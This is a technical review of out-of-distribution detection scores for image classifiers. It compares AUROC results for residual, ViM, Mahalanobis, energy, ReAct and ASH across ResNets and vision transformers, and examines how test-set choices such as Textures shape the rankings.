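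### OpenOOD v1.5 on ResNets

The table gives the AUROCs, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues measured. The best of the eight scores in each column is in bold. The network is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
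| Softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | **83.34** | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | **80.91** | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 58.69 | 69.39 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 80.15 | **82.92** | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| KNN | **90.64** | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
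| ViM | 88.68 | **93.48** | 74.98 | 81.70 | 78.68 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 80.77 | 80.39 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.20 | 80.58 | 82.38 | **93.90** | **78.17** | **95.74** |

ReAct and ASH, the methods to beat on ImageNet-1K, both change the network's activations before computing an energy score. ReAct caps each activation in the feature at a fixed value, so a few unusually large activations cannot produce high logits by themselves. ASH sets the smaller activations in a late layer to zero and adjusts the ones that remain.

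Six of the eight scores, all but ReAct and the plain Mahalanobis score, come first in at least one column. Some of the leads are tiny. On CIFAR-100 near shift, five scores are within 0.8 points of one another. ASH comes first in three columns on the ImageNet sets but last on CIFAR-10, where it scores 12 points below plain energy on near shift.

The maximum softmax probability is hard to beat on near shift. The best competitor leads it by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and about 2 on ImageNet-1K, and none of the seven other scores beats it on ImageNet-200. On far shift, at least one score beats it on each set, by as much as 10.5 points on ImageNet-1K.

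ViM shows the contrast between near and far shift most clearly. On ImageNet-1K, it scores 72.1% on near shift, below the softmax probability's 76.0%, but 92.7% on far shift, above the softmax probability's 85.2%. It also trails on near shift by 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 points on ImageNet-200. The exception is CIFAR-10, where ViM leads on near shift by 0.65 points, a small margin given that its result had a standard deviation of 0.28 over three training runs.

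Comparing ViM with energy comes closer to isolating the residual, because ViM is energy plus a scaled residual. Adding the residual raises far-shift AUROC on all four sets, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. On near shift, it lowers AUROC by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 3.8 on each of the ImageNet sets, but raises it by 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop may come from the weight $\alpha$, which ViM computes from training averages. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying $\alpha$ by other factors gave no overall improvement, but they did not test this on SSB-hard or NINCO, where a smaller weight might reduce the drop.

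On near shift, KNN does worse relative to the softmax probability as the number of classes grows. It is 2.6 points ahead with 10 classes, level with 100, 1.8 behind with 200 and 4.9 behind with 1,000. The networks and image sizes also change, so the number of classes may not be the cause. On far shift, KNN is ahead at all four class counts.

The plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on ImageNet-1K near shift, and the older variant that pools several layers scores 49.7%. Wang and colleagues obtained much higher Mahalanobis results on other networks.

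ReAct and ASH still lead on far shift without OpenOOD's tuning on OpenImage-O images, which might have favoured them. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) instead held out 50 ImageNet classes to stand in for unknown ones. On a ResNet-50, ASH then averaged 78.2% on near shift and 95.4% on far shift, ReAct 77.5% and 92.8%, and KNN 70.6% and 90.4%. All six figures are within a percentage point of OpenOOD's.

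A more general test supports this. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that choosing a single constant of a Mahalanobis-type score on OpenOOD's validation images did not inflate the results, but that more flexible fits did. A linear score fitted to the whole feature vector averaged 98.9% across 11 ImageNet networks when the fit included other images from the test set's source, and 91.7% when it did not. ReAct and ASH have few settings, so tuning them should not inflate their results either, although Lee and Kang did not run this test on either of them.

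The near-shift ranking depends on the measure. *RankOOD* (2025) lists OpenOOD's near-shift FPR@95 (lower is better) on ImageNet-200 as 54.0% for relative Mahalanobis, 59.2% for ViM, 60.2% for both KNN and energy, 62.5% for ReAct and 64.9% for ASH. ViM is one point better than energy on this measure, although its AUROC is 3.8 points lower.

### How much of the far-shift lead comes from Textures?

OpenOOD's far-shift figure for ImageNet-1K averages three quite different test sets. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) gives the results for each set on the ResNet-50. OpenOOD's main table omits the residual, but Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) measured it alone on the same network in *OpenMIBOOD*, alongside their medical-image benchmark. The last column is the average of the iNaturalist and OpenImage-O results.

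| Score, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures | Average without Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 88.41 | 84.86 | 82.43 | 86.6 |
| Residual | 52.13 | 61.02 | 87.81 | 56.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.67 | 69.27 | 89.80 | 66.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 87.24 | 85.84 | 86.08 | 86.5 |
| KNN | 86.41 | 87.04 | 97.09 | 86.7 |
| ViM | 89.56 | 90.50 | **97.97** | 90.0 |
| ReAct | 96.34 | 91.87 | 92.79 | 94.1 |
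| ASH | **97.07** | **93.26** | 96.90 | **95.2** |

ViM leads the softmax probability by 15.5 points on Textures, 5.6 on OpenImage-O and about 1 on iNaturalist, so Textures accounts for about 70% of its far-shift lead. KNN's far-shift lead over the softmax probability comes entirely from Textures.

The residual alone beats the softmax probability only on Textures, by 5.4 points. On iNaturalist it does little better than guessing. For near shift, Gutbrod and colleagues measured 54.6% on NINCO and 42.1% on SSB-hard, an average of 48.4%. The SSB-hard result is worse than guessing, so reversing the sign of the score would improve detection on that set.

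The residual scores much worse in these figures than the ViM results suggest. ViM reaches 90.5% on OpenImage-O, but its residual alone reaches only 61.0%, so most of ViM's performance on that set must come from the energy term.

ViM, which adds a residual to an energy score, shows the same pattern on ImageNet-200. *RankOOD* reports an FPR@95 on Textures of 41.4% for energy and 20.4% for ViM. On OpenImage-O the rate falls only from 36.7% to 33.9%, and on iNaturalist it rises from 26.4% to 27.3%. Textures accounts for about nine-tenths of the net improvement on far shift.

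Judging by the two Mahalanobis rows, distance from the training set as a whole seems to be a good signal for textures but a misleading one for most other images. The relative Mahalanobis score discounts this distance, which on the ResNet-50 raises AUROC by 23.6 points on iNaturalist and 16.6 on OpenImage-O but lowers it by 3.7 on Textures. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a similar weakness on ImageNet-200, where relative Mahalanobis reaches 90.6% on iNaturalist but only 86.8% on Textures. The residual also measures distance from the training set as a whole, since it ignores class.

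KNN follows the same pattern on smaller networks. In the tuning experiments with held-out classes, it scored 93.6% on Textures with a MobileNet-V2, but 62.3% on iNaturalist and 56.7% on SSB-hard. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, Lee and Kang measured 95.1% on Textures and 58.9% on SSB-hard.

Wang and colleagues warned about relying on Textures. They argued that a test set with one central topic is easy to "hack", because a score can do very well on it by exploiting a single property. As a rough measure of this, they subtracted the average AUROC of nine scores on BiT from the best one. The difference was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O.

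### The residual alone on BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d

The residual does much better on the three convolutional networks that Wang and colleagues tested. BiT is a 101-layer ResNet variant with a different form of normalisation, RepVGG is a plainer design in the style of the older VGG networks, and ResNet-50d is a modified ResNet-50. All three classify ImageNet-1K with 80% to 81% accuracy, compared with 76% for OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

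The table includes KL matching, the strongest of the scores based only on logits or probabilities in these tests. It averages the softmax probabilities of the training images assigned to each class, then measures how far a new image's probabilities diverge from the closest average.

| Network | Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Softmax probability | 84.16 | 79.80 | 87.92 | 57.12 |
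| BiT | KL matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | **92.95** | 65.68 |
| BiT | Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 |
| BiT | ViM | **91.54** | **98.92** | 89.30 | **83.87** |
| RepVGG | Softmax probability | 85.06 | 78.58 | 87.11 | 61.65 |
| RepVGG | KL matching | 86.80 | 83.18 | 89.06 | 66.36 |
| RepVGG | Residual | 82.51 | 93.05 | 86.09 | 75.11 |
| RepVGG | ViM | **89.27** | **93.69** | **91.35** | **76.93** |
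| ResNet-50d | Softmax probability | 84.50 | 82.75 | 88.58 | 56.13 |
| ResNet-50d | KL matching | 87.31 | 86.07 | **90.48** | 67.00 |
| ResNet-50d | Residual | 87.64 | 94.62 | 84.63 | **81.15** |
| ResNet-50d | ViM | **90.76** | **95.84** | 89.26 | 81.02 |

On BiT, the residual reaches 97.7% on Textures, almost 11 points above the best logit or softmax score. On iNaturalist, it reaches only 76.8%, while the ordinary softmax probability reaches 87.9%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the residual also accepts 11% of the Textures images and 80% of the iNaturalist ones.

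RepVGG and ResNet-50d show the same reversal in a milder form. The residual beats the softmax probability on Textures by 14.5 and 11.9 points and trails it on iNaturalist by 1.0 and 4.0.

The residual leads the softmax probability by an average of 6.9 points on BiT, 6.1 on RepVGG and 9.0 on ResNet-50d across all four sets. The leads shrink to 1.0, 3.6 and 3.7 points without ImageNet-O, whose images were picked to make the softmax probability fail. If Textures is also excluded, the residual trails on all three networks, by 7.4, 1.8 and 0.4 points.

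*GEN*, a paper that proposes a new softmax-based score, reruns these tests. The residual's AUROCs on the three networks are all within 1.2 points of the originals. ReAct's results changed more. On RepVGG, it averaged 49.1% in the tests of Wang and colleagues and 65.4% in the rerun, while plain energy averaged about 76% in both. Clipping the activations therefore makes energy much worse on RepVGG, and ReAct's strong results in OpenOOD don't extend to every convolutional network.

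ViM has the highest four-set average on each of the three networks. Adding the residual improves energy on every set, even on iNaturalist with BiT, where the residual alone is much weaker than energy. The residual can therefore contain information that the logits lack, even when it performs worse alone. *GEN* gives another example, from six classifiers, three of which are transformers. On SUN scene photographs, its new softmax score averaged 85.0% and the residual 78.5%, but their product reached 88.5%.

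### Do near-shift images leave little residual?

Wang and colleagues measured the average residual of each OOD set on BiT. The order matches the order of the AUROCs exactly.

| OOD set, BiT | Average residual | AUROC of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.76 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.58 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.57 |
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.66 |

On average, Textures features lie 75% farther outside the subspace than iNaturalist features, while the other two sets are within 11% of iNaturalist. The residual therefore separates Textures from ImageNet almost perfectly but does poorly on iNaturalist, whose features stay close to the subspace. This explains the reversal only in a narrow sense. The average residual is the average of the score itself, so the columns match almost automatically, and the match doesn't explain why some images have small residuals.

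One explanation is that images resembling the training classes use the same feature directions as those classes. A dog breed missing from ImageNet still has fur, ears and a muzzle, which the network has learned to represent. Its feature would then be a new combination of directions the network already uses, and any combination of directions in the principal subspace stays in that subspace. A close-up of woven fabric contains no object, so its feature might involve directions that training images rarely use.

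Several results fit this explanation. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, the residual averages 48.4% on near shift and 67.0% on far shift. Adding a residual to energy worsens detection on near shift in three of the four benchmarks, but never on far shift. Zöngür and colleagues found that, on near shift, the part of the feature that strongly affects the logits worked better than the part that barely affects them.

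Results for the Mahalanobis score provide further support. This score uses class means and distances inside the principal subspace, so it should detect some of the images that the residual misses because they combine familiar directions in an unfamiliar way. On BiT, Wang and colleagues measured 85.7% for the Mahalanobis score on iNaturalist, 8.9 points above the residual, although the two were almost equal on Textures. It also scored higher than the residual on iNaturalist by 3.1 points with RepVGG and 4.9 with ResNet-50d. However, some of the gain could come from the way the Mahalanobis score reweights directions outside the subspace.

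Other results fit badly. OpenOOD counts iNaturalist as far shift, and logit scores detect it fairly easily, yet on the ResNet-50 the residual does slightly worse on it than on NINCO, a near-shift set. Without Textures, the residual's AUROCs on the other four sets range from 42% to 61%, and the values for near and far sets overlap. Conversely, ImageNet-O is the hardest set for the softmax probability on BiT, but its images leave larger residuals than those of iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. Evidently, an image can get a confident prediction even when its feature is not close to the subspace.

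On RepVGG, iNaturalist is the residual's second-best set, ahead of OpenImage-O. This conflicts with the explanation Wang and colleagues gave for iNaturalist, that telling its species apart requires fine distinctions between classes. If that were the reason, the residual's AUROC on iNaturalist should be low on every network.

Scene photographs are a further test because they differ in kind from ImageNet's mostly object-centred pictures. If a large difference in content were enough to push features out of the subspace, the residual should do well on them. In the *GEN* results, the residual averaged 78.5% on SUN and 75.5% on Places over the six classifiers, compared with 84.0% and 82.2% for the softmax probability. Wang and colleagues object that many images in these two sets are indistinguishable from ImageNet images. That would lower the results for every score, but it wouldn't by itself explain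 why the residual does worse than the softmax probability.

The 42.1% AUROC on SSB-hard is a separate problem for the idea that near-shift features reuse the training directions. If they used those directions just as training features do, their residuals would look ordinary and AUROC would be about 50%. An AUROC below 50% means that SSB-hard images tend to leave smaller residuals than ImageNet images do.

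Feature length could explain this. Guan and colleagues found that OOD features on an ImageNet ResNet-50 tended to be shorter than in-distribution ones, and a shorter feature at the same angle to the subspace has a smaller residual. If residuals followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a quarter of their mean, and OOD features had the usual angles but were 8% shorter, the residual's AUROC would be roughly 41%. Guan and colleagues estimated about that difference in length for Places. The standard deviation is assumed, and they did not measure SSB-hard, so this shows only that a modest difference in length would be enough.

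Feature length may also contribute to the poor result on iNaturalist, one of the sets where Guan and colleagues found that shorter features mask wider angles to the subspace.

Measuring the angle and the length separately on SSB-hard and NINCO would help decide between the two explanations. If near-shift images reuse the training directions, the share of each feature's length that lies outside the subspace should be about the same as for ImageNet images, and dividing the residual by the length should raise AUROC only to about 50%. If AUROC rose well above 50%, differences in length were masking a real difference in direction. A share outside the subspace as large as that of Textures features would rule out the reuse explanation.

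CIFAR-10 might be an exception because it has only ten classes. A network trained to separate so few classes may concentrate its training features in fewer directions, so the features of new objects from CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet would more often fall outside them. With 100 or more classes, the training features would cover more of the directions that new objects' features occupy. ViM's results fit this idea only loosely, since adding the residual lowers detection performance more on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-1K, which has ten times as many classes.

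For ImageNet convolutional networks, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the reuse explanation. The residual reliably detects textures, but how well it detects other images varies with the network. On iNaturalist it ranges from 52% on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 to 86% on RepVGG. It may detect textures well partly because these networks average their last activations over all positions in the image. A texture repeats the same local pattern everywhere, so a few activations could reach averages that an object against a background would rarely produce. If so, an image made by tiling one small patch of an ordinary ImageNet photograph should also have a large residual.

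## What changes on vision transformers?

On vision transformers, the residual score's good results no longer depend on Textures. It beats the maximum softmax probability on all four ImageNet test sets with each of the three transformers that Wang and colleagues tested. ViM outperforms the residual score on all three transformers, and the Mahalanobis score outperforms it on two. On transformers fine-tuned for smaller data sets, residual and reconstruction scores are among the best for both near and far shift. ReAct and ASH, which lead on the ImageNet ResNet-50, lose their advantage.

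### From image patches to a feature

A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. It adds position information to these vectors and includes one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't represent any patch. The vectors then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Attention lets the class token gather information from the whole image. The token's final value, after normalisation, is the feature $h$.

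The normalisation matters for feature scores. If $u$ is the class token's vector after the last block, and $\bar u$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its 768 coordinates, then

$$h_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{u_i - \bar u}{s} + \beta_i ,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned constants, the same for every image. Before these constants come in, the coordinates always sum to zero and the vector always has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Convolutional features are quite different. Most come from activations that cannot be negative, and their length can vary freely. On a ViT, length differences can arise only from the learned constants, which may weaken the effect that hides OOD images from the PCA error on a ResNet-50.

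The two other transformers in these tests are DeiT and Swin. DeiT-base has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe. Swin-base starts from smaller patches, limits attention to local windows and progressively merges neighbouring patches. It averages the normalised vectors over all positions, much as a convolutional network does, instead of using a class token. Its feature has 1,024 dimensions.

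### The residual on ViT, Swin and DeiT

The table gives AUROCs in percent for ImageNet-1K classifiers, with the best of the five scores for each network in bold.

| Network | Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Softmax probability | 92.53 | 87.10 | 96.11 | 81.86 | 89.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | Energy | 97.11 | 93.39 | 98.66 | 90.46 | 94.90 |
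| ViT-B/16 | Residual | 92.72 | 92.21 | 98.57 | 88.23 | 92.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis | 97.48 | 94.24 | **99.54** | **92.81** | 96.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViM | **97.61** | **95.34** | 99.41 | 92.55 | **96.23** |
| Swin | Softmax probability | 91.35 | 85.21 | 94.76 | 78.97 | 87.57 |
| Swin | Energy | 90.93 | 82.62 | 95.22 | 82.29 | 87.77 |
| Swin | Residual | 94.64 | 91.31 | 98.89 | 86.68 | 92.88 |
| Swin | Mahalanobis | 94.57 | 89.92 | 98.69 | 85.46 | 92.16 |
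| Swin | ViM | **96.04** | **92.34** | **99.28** | **88.78** | **94.11** |
| DeiT | Softmax probability | 84.04 | 81.99 | 88.25 | 63.65 | 79.48 |
| DeiT | Energy | 74.50 | 77.47 | 78.63 | 60.60 | 72.80 |
| DeiT | Residual | 88.07 | 82.68 | 91.32 | 74.54 | 84.15 |
| DeiT | Mahalanobis | 89.03 | 83.58 | 91.56 | **75.95** | 85.03 |
| DeiT | ViM | **89.13** | **84.42** | **92.15** | 75.30 | **85.25** |

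The ViM entry for ImageNet-O with DeiT differs from the published table. Wang and colleagues print 95.30%, but their average of 85.25% is correct only if the entry is 75.30%, so the printed figure must be a misprint.

Among the six networks in the study, which include convolutional ones, the residual alone beats the Mahalanobis score only on Swin and loses to energy only on ViT-B/16. Its lead over Mahalanobis on Swin comes almost entirely from Textures and ImageNet-O, where it is ahead by 1.4 and 1.2 points. On the other two datasets, the scores are within 0.2 points of each other.

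Leaving out ImageNet-O doesn't change the order of the five scores on ViT-B/16 or DeiT. On Swin, it only moves the softmax probability ahead of energy. Without that set, the residual still leads the softmax probability by 2.6 points on both ViT-B/16 and DeiT and by 4.5 on Swin, so its lead depends less on ImageNet-O than it did on the convolutional networks.

ViM combines the residual with energy, and how much the residual adds depends on the network. Adding it to energy raises AUROC by only 1.3 points on ViT-B/16 but by 12.5 points on DeiT. Adding energy to the residual on DeiT raises AUROC by 1.1 points, so nearly all of ViM's performance there comes from the residual. The residual compares less favourably on DeiT when measured by FPR95.

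### Textures is no longer the residual's best set

The biggest change from convolutional networks is which dataset the residual detects best. It does best on Textures with BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d, but with all three transformers it does best on iNaturalist, followed by OpenImage-O, Textures and ImageNet-O. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the residual accepts 80% of iNaturalist images on BiT but only 6.6% on ViT-B/16.

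BiT and DeiT are the fairest pair for judging the architecture, because both learned from ImageNet-1K alone and classify it about equally well, with 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy. The residual's averages are almost identical, at 84.14% on BiT and 84.15% on DeiT. The averages conceal a large exchange between test sets:

| OOD set | Residual on BiT | Residual on DeiT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 97.66 | 82.68 | −15.0 |
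| ImageNet-O | 81.57 | 74.54 | −7.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 80.58 | 88.07 | +7.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.76 | 91.32 | +14.6 |

Changing the architecture doesn't by itself make the residual better on average. But a benchmark with more texture images would favour the residual on BiT, and one with more species photographs would favour it on DeiT. The two models' training recipes also differ, so a proper test would train both architectures the same way.

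Wang and colleagues noticed that ViT-B/16 was less competitive on Textures. They suggest that it responds strongly to local patches, so a texture that resembles part of a known object looks in-distribution even without the whole object. From BiT to ViT-B/16, AUROC on Textures falls from 97.7% to 92.2% for the residual and from 97.3% to 94.2% for the Mahalanobis score, but it rises from 79.8% to 87.1% for the softmax probability and from 81.1% to 93.4% for energy. If the response to local patches were the main reason, these last two scores should fall too, since logits depend on the same feature. The change seems specific to the directions outside the main training variation.

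Swin averages over positions, as convolutional networks do, yet its residual scores 7.6 points lower on Textures than on iNaturalist. This weakens the idea that averaging makes textures easy for the residual to detect on convolutional networks. Averaging might still contribute on those networks, where the activations have no fixed length before the average, but it can't be enough on its own.

### ReAct and ASH lose ground

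Zhang and colleagues also ran their ImageNet-1K benchmark on ViT-B/16 and on Swin-T, a smaller Swin. ASH and ReAct did worse on these transformers than on ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis score did better, so the ResNet-50 ranking does not apply to them.

Wang and colleagues' results for ReAct look milder, since it still improves energy on every transformer, by 0.2 points on ViT-B/16, 2.4 on Swin and 4.6 on DeiT. These gains are smaller than the 6.1 points on BiT and 11.9 on ResNet-50d, and ReAct trails the Mahalanobis score and ViM on all three transformers. Wang and colleagues set the cap at the 99th percentile of the training activations because the usual 90th percentile worked much worse on BiT and ViT-B/16. A cap that high changes few activations, so it can't help or hurt much.

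The form of the feature probably explains why both methods do worse. ReAct caps only large positive activations. Suppose a class has weights (1, −1) and an unusual image gives the feature (5, −5), for a logit of 10. A cap of 2 changes the feature to (2, −5) and the logit to 7, so the extreme negative activation keeps its full effect. This cannot happen on most convolutional networks because their activations are never negative.

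ASH has a further problem on ViTs because it uses the sum of all the original activations to rescale the ones it keeps. When activations are non-negative, that sum measures how strongly the network responded to the image. On a ViT, normalisation makes the activations sum to zero before the learned constants are applied, so the final sum largely reflects those constants instead of the strength of the response. A version of ASH that ranks activations by absolute value and rescales by the sum of absolute values would test this explanation.

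The improvement in relative Mahalanobis fits the results on ViT-B/16, where the ordinary Mahalanobis score, which uses class information, beats the class-blind residual by 4.8 points on OpenImage-O and 4.6 on ImageNet-O. The improvement fits the Swin results less well, since class means bring no advantage over the residual there. None of the four sets that Wang and colleagues used belongs to OpenOOD's near-shift group, so we can't tell from their results whether the residual alone still fails on SSB-hard and NINCO when the network is a transformer.

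### Does the missing null space explain these results?

If the classifier weights of ViT-B/16 and DeiT have full rank, they have no null space, so every change to the feature alters at least one logit. This suggests that energy should do well on both networks and that a residual should add little to it.

The next table tests the prediction on all six networks. The third column gives the smallest null space that the dimensions allow, and the last gives the improvement in average AUROC from energy to ViM.

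| Network | Feature dimensions | Null space, at least | Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | Energy | Gain from the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 1,560 | no | 76.38 | +11.4 |
| BiT | 2,048 | 1,048 | no | 78.48 | +12.4 |
| ResNet-50d | 2,048 | 1,048 | no | 71.08 | +18.1 |
| Swin | 1,024 | 24 | yes | 87.77 | +6.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 0 | yes | 94.90 | +1.3 |
| DeiT | 768 | 0 | no | 72.80 | +12.5 |

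Whether a network was pretrained on a larger data set separates the small gains from the large ones on all six networks, though six are too few to settle the matter. The size of the null space fits only five of them. The gain is large on the three networks with a large null space and small on two of the others, but it is also large on DeiT. DeiT has as many features and classes as ViT-B/16, yet energy does 22 points worse on it and the residual adds more than nine times as much.

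A short calculation makes the case against the null space stronger. When $W$ has full rank and there are at least as many classes as feature dimensions, $(W^\top)^+ W^\top = I$. Applying the pseudoinverse to the logits then recovers the shifted feature:

$$(W^\top)^+ l = (W^\top)^+ (W^\top h + b) = h + (W^\top)^+ b = h - o .$$

The residual is therefore a function of the logits alone,

$$S_{\text{res}}(x) = \lVert R^\top (W^\top)^+ l \rVert .$$

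The 1,000 logits of an image and the fixed matrices $W$ and $R$ determine its residual exactly, so the residual beats energy by 11.4 points on DeiT without using any information about the image beyond its logits. Energy does badly there because reducing the 1,000 logits to one number discards the useful pattern among them.

Other logit scores confirm this. KL matching, which uses only the softmax probabilities, averages 83.5% on DeiT, within 0.7 points of the residual. The plain softmax probability reaches 79.5%, maximum logit 76.8% and energy 72.8%. The overall level of the logits seems to be misleading on DeiT, since maximum logit and energy depend on it and the softmax probability does not. These last three scores rank in the same order on ResNet-50d, at 78.0%, 75.4% and 71.1% for softmax probability, maximum logit and energy, although that network has a large null space.

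Even without a null space, DeiT's classifier may give some directions so little weight that the energy score hardly responds to them. The smallest singular values of $W$ would show whether DeiT and ViT-B/16 differ in this respect, which can't be determined by counting dimensions.

### Early results on CIFAR

Interest in feature scores on transformers goes back to Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021). *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* addressed one of the hardest standard tests of the time, telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. Fort et al. took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned each on one of the two CIFAR sets, and compared the Mahalanobis score on the penultimate feature with the softmax probability.

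| Network | CIFAR-100 in, CIFAR-10 out: Mahalanobis | Softmax | CIFAR-10 in, CIFAR-100 out: Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 81.71 | 81.15 | 95.52 | 85.87 |
| BiT, 101 layers, 3× width | 90.10 | 83.69 | 94.55 | 85.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.53 | 91.89 | 98.42 | 97.68 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 front end | 96.23 | 92.08 | 98.52 | 97.75 |
| MLP-Mixer | 95.31 | 90.22 | 97.85 | 96.28 |

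The transformers do better than the convolutional networks with both scores. Classification accuracy doesn't explain the gap, since the larger BiT is slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than ViT-B/16 (91.6% against 91.0%). Attention doesn't seem to be essential, because MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but has no attention, nearly matches ViT-B/16. For comparison, Fort and colleagues sorted the images by hand in an easier version of the task and estimated human performance at 96%.

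The Mahalanobis score's lead over the softmax probability is smaller on ViT-B/16 than on the larger BiT, at 3.6 points versus 6.4 in one direction and 0.7 versus 9.2 in the other. The move to a transformer therefore helped the softmax probability more, although these results are sometimes read as favoring the Mahalanobis score on transformers.

The lead on CIFAR-100 is also less secure than it looks in the table. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment five times. With the Mahalanobis score, the best run reached 95.2%, close to the original figure, but the average was 91.1% with a standard deviation of 7.9. If the best run had the highest AUROC of the five, at least one run must have fallen below 80%. The softmax probability averaged 89.0% with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the 2.1-point difference between the averages is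 well within the variation between runs. The runs varied much less with CIFAR-10 as the training set, where the two scores averaged 98.0% and 96.7% with standard deviations below 0.4.

### One protocol for VGG-13 and a fine-tuned ViT

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a residual, which neither of these CIFAR studies did. They applied 22 scores to a convolutional network and a transformer under the same rules. Half of the scores use the logits, the softmax probabilities or a learned confidence output. The other half use the penultimate feature and include the residual, the PCA error, kernel PCA, ViM and the Mahalanobis score. They used the version of the PCA error that divides by the length of the feature.

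The convolutional network is a VGG-13 trained from scratch with three different losses, giving 280 networks. The transformer is a pretrained ViT, fine-tuned to give 40 more. Most of them came from the project behind *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, so the instability of ViT runs on CIFAR-100 could affect these results too.

#### Near, mid and far groups

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured four distances from each training set to the OOD sets in CLIP's feature space, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the OOD sets into three groups. Two of the distances compare the overall distributions of images, one is the distance to the nearest class average, and one is the distance to the nearest class name.

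| Training set | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or its 20-class version | the other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet | iSUN, LSUN cropped, LSUN resized, SVHN | Places365, Textures |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iSUN, LSUN cropped, LSUN resized | Places365, Textures | SVHN |

iSUN and LSUN contain photographs of scenes. The house numbers of SVHN count as mid for CIFAR but far for Tiny ImageNet, which shows how much the labels depend on the training set. The mid group for CIFAR also has a weakness. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized LSUN images from OpenOOD because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, so a score could do well in this group partly by detecting the artefacts.

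#### AUGRC and its relation to AUROC

The main measure, AUGRC, is the average of a fraction calculated after each test input is accepted, starting with the least anomalous. The fraction is the number of failures accepted so far divided by the total number of test inputs. Only OOD images count as failures here, because the comparison leaves out misclassified in-distribution images.

In this setting AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC. Let $q$ be the share of OOD images among the test inputs. A pair of one OOD and one in-distribution image adds to the total only if the detector accepts the OOD image first, which happens with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$. Pairs of two OOD images add a constant. For large test sets,

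$$\text{AUGRC} = q(1-q)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 .$$

With equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, an AUROC of 90% gives an AUGRC of 0.150, and 80% gives 0.175. For any one network and OOD set, the two measures therefore rank the scores identically, so the choice of AUGRC can't explain a disagreement with OpenOOD. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also report ranks from an older measure, AURC, which divides by the number of accepted inputs instead of all inputs. AURC gives more weight to OOD images that the detector scores as strongly in-distribution, so it can rank the scores differently.

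#### Groups of tied winners

To find the scores that tie with the best, the study ranks all scores within each combination of conditions and first tests whether their average ranks differ. If they do, it compares every pair of scores at the 5% level and looks for sets in which no pair differs significantly. The winning group is the set that contains the best-ranked score. For example, if A ranks first and differs significantly from C but not from B, the winning group is A and B, even if B and C don't differ significantly.

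The pairwise tests do not correct for the large number of comparisons. A correction would keep every reported winner but could add others, so a score's inclusion in a winning group is better evidence than its exclusion. Inclusion also does not show how far ahead a score is.

The table lists the scores that appear most often in the winning groups.

| Shift | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
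| Near | energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | PCA error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, maximum logit, normalised Mahalanobis |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA, on three of the four training sets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

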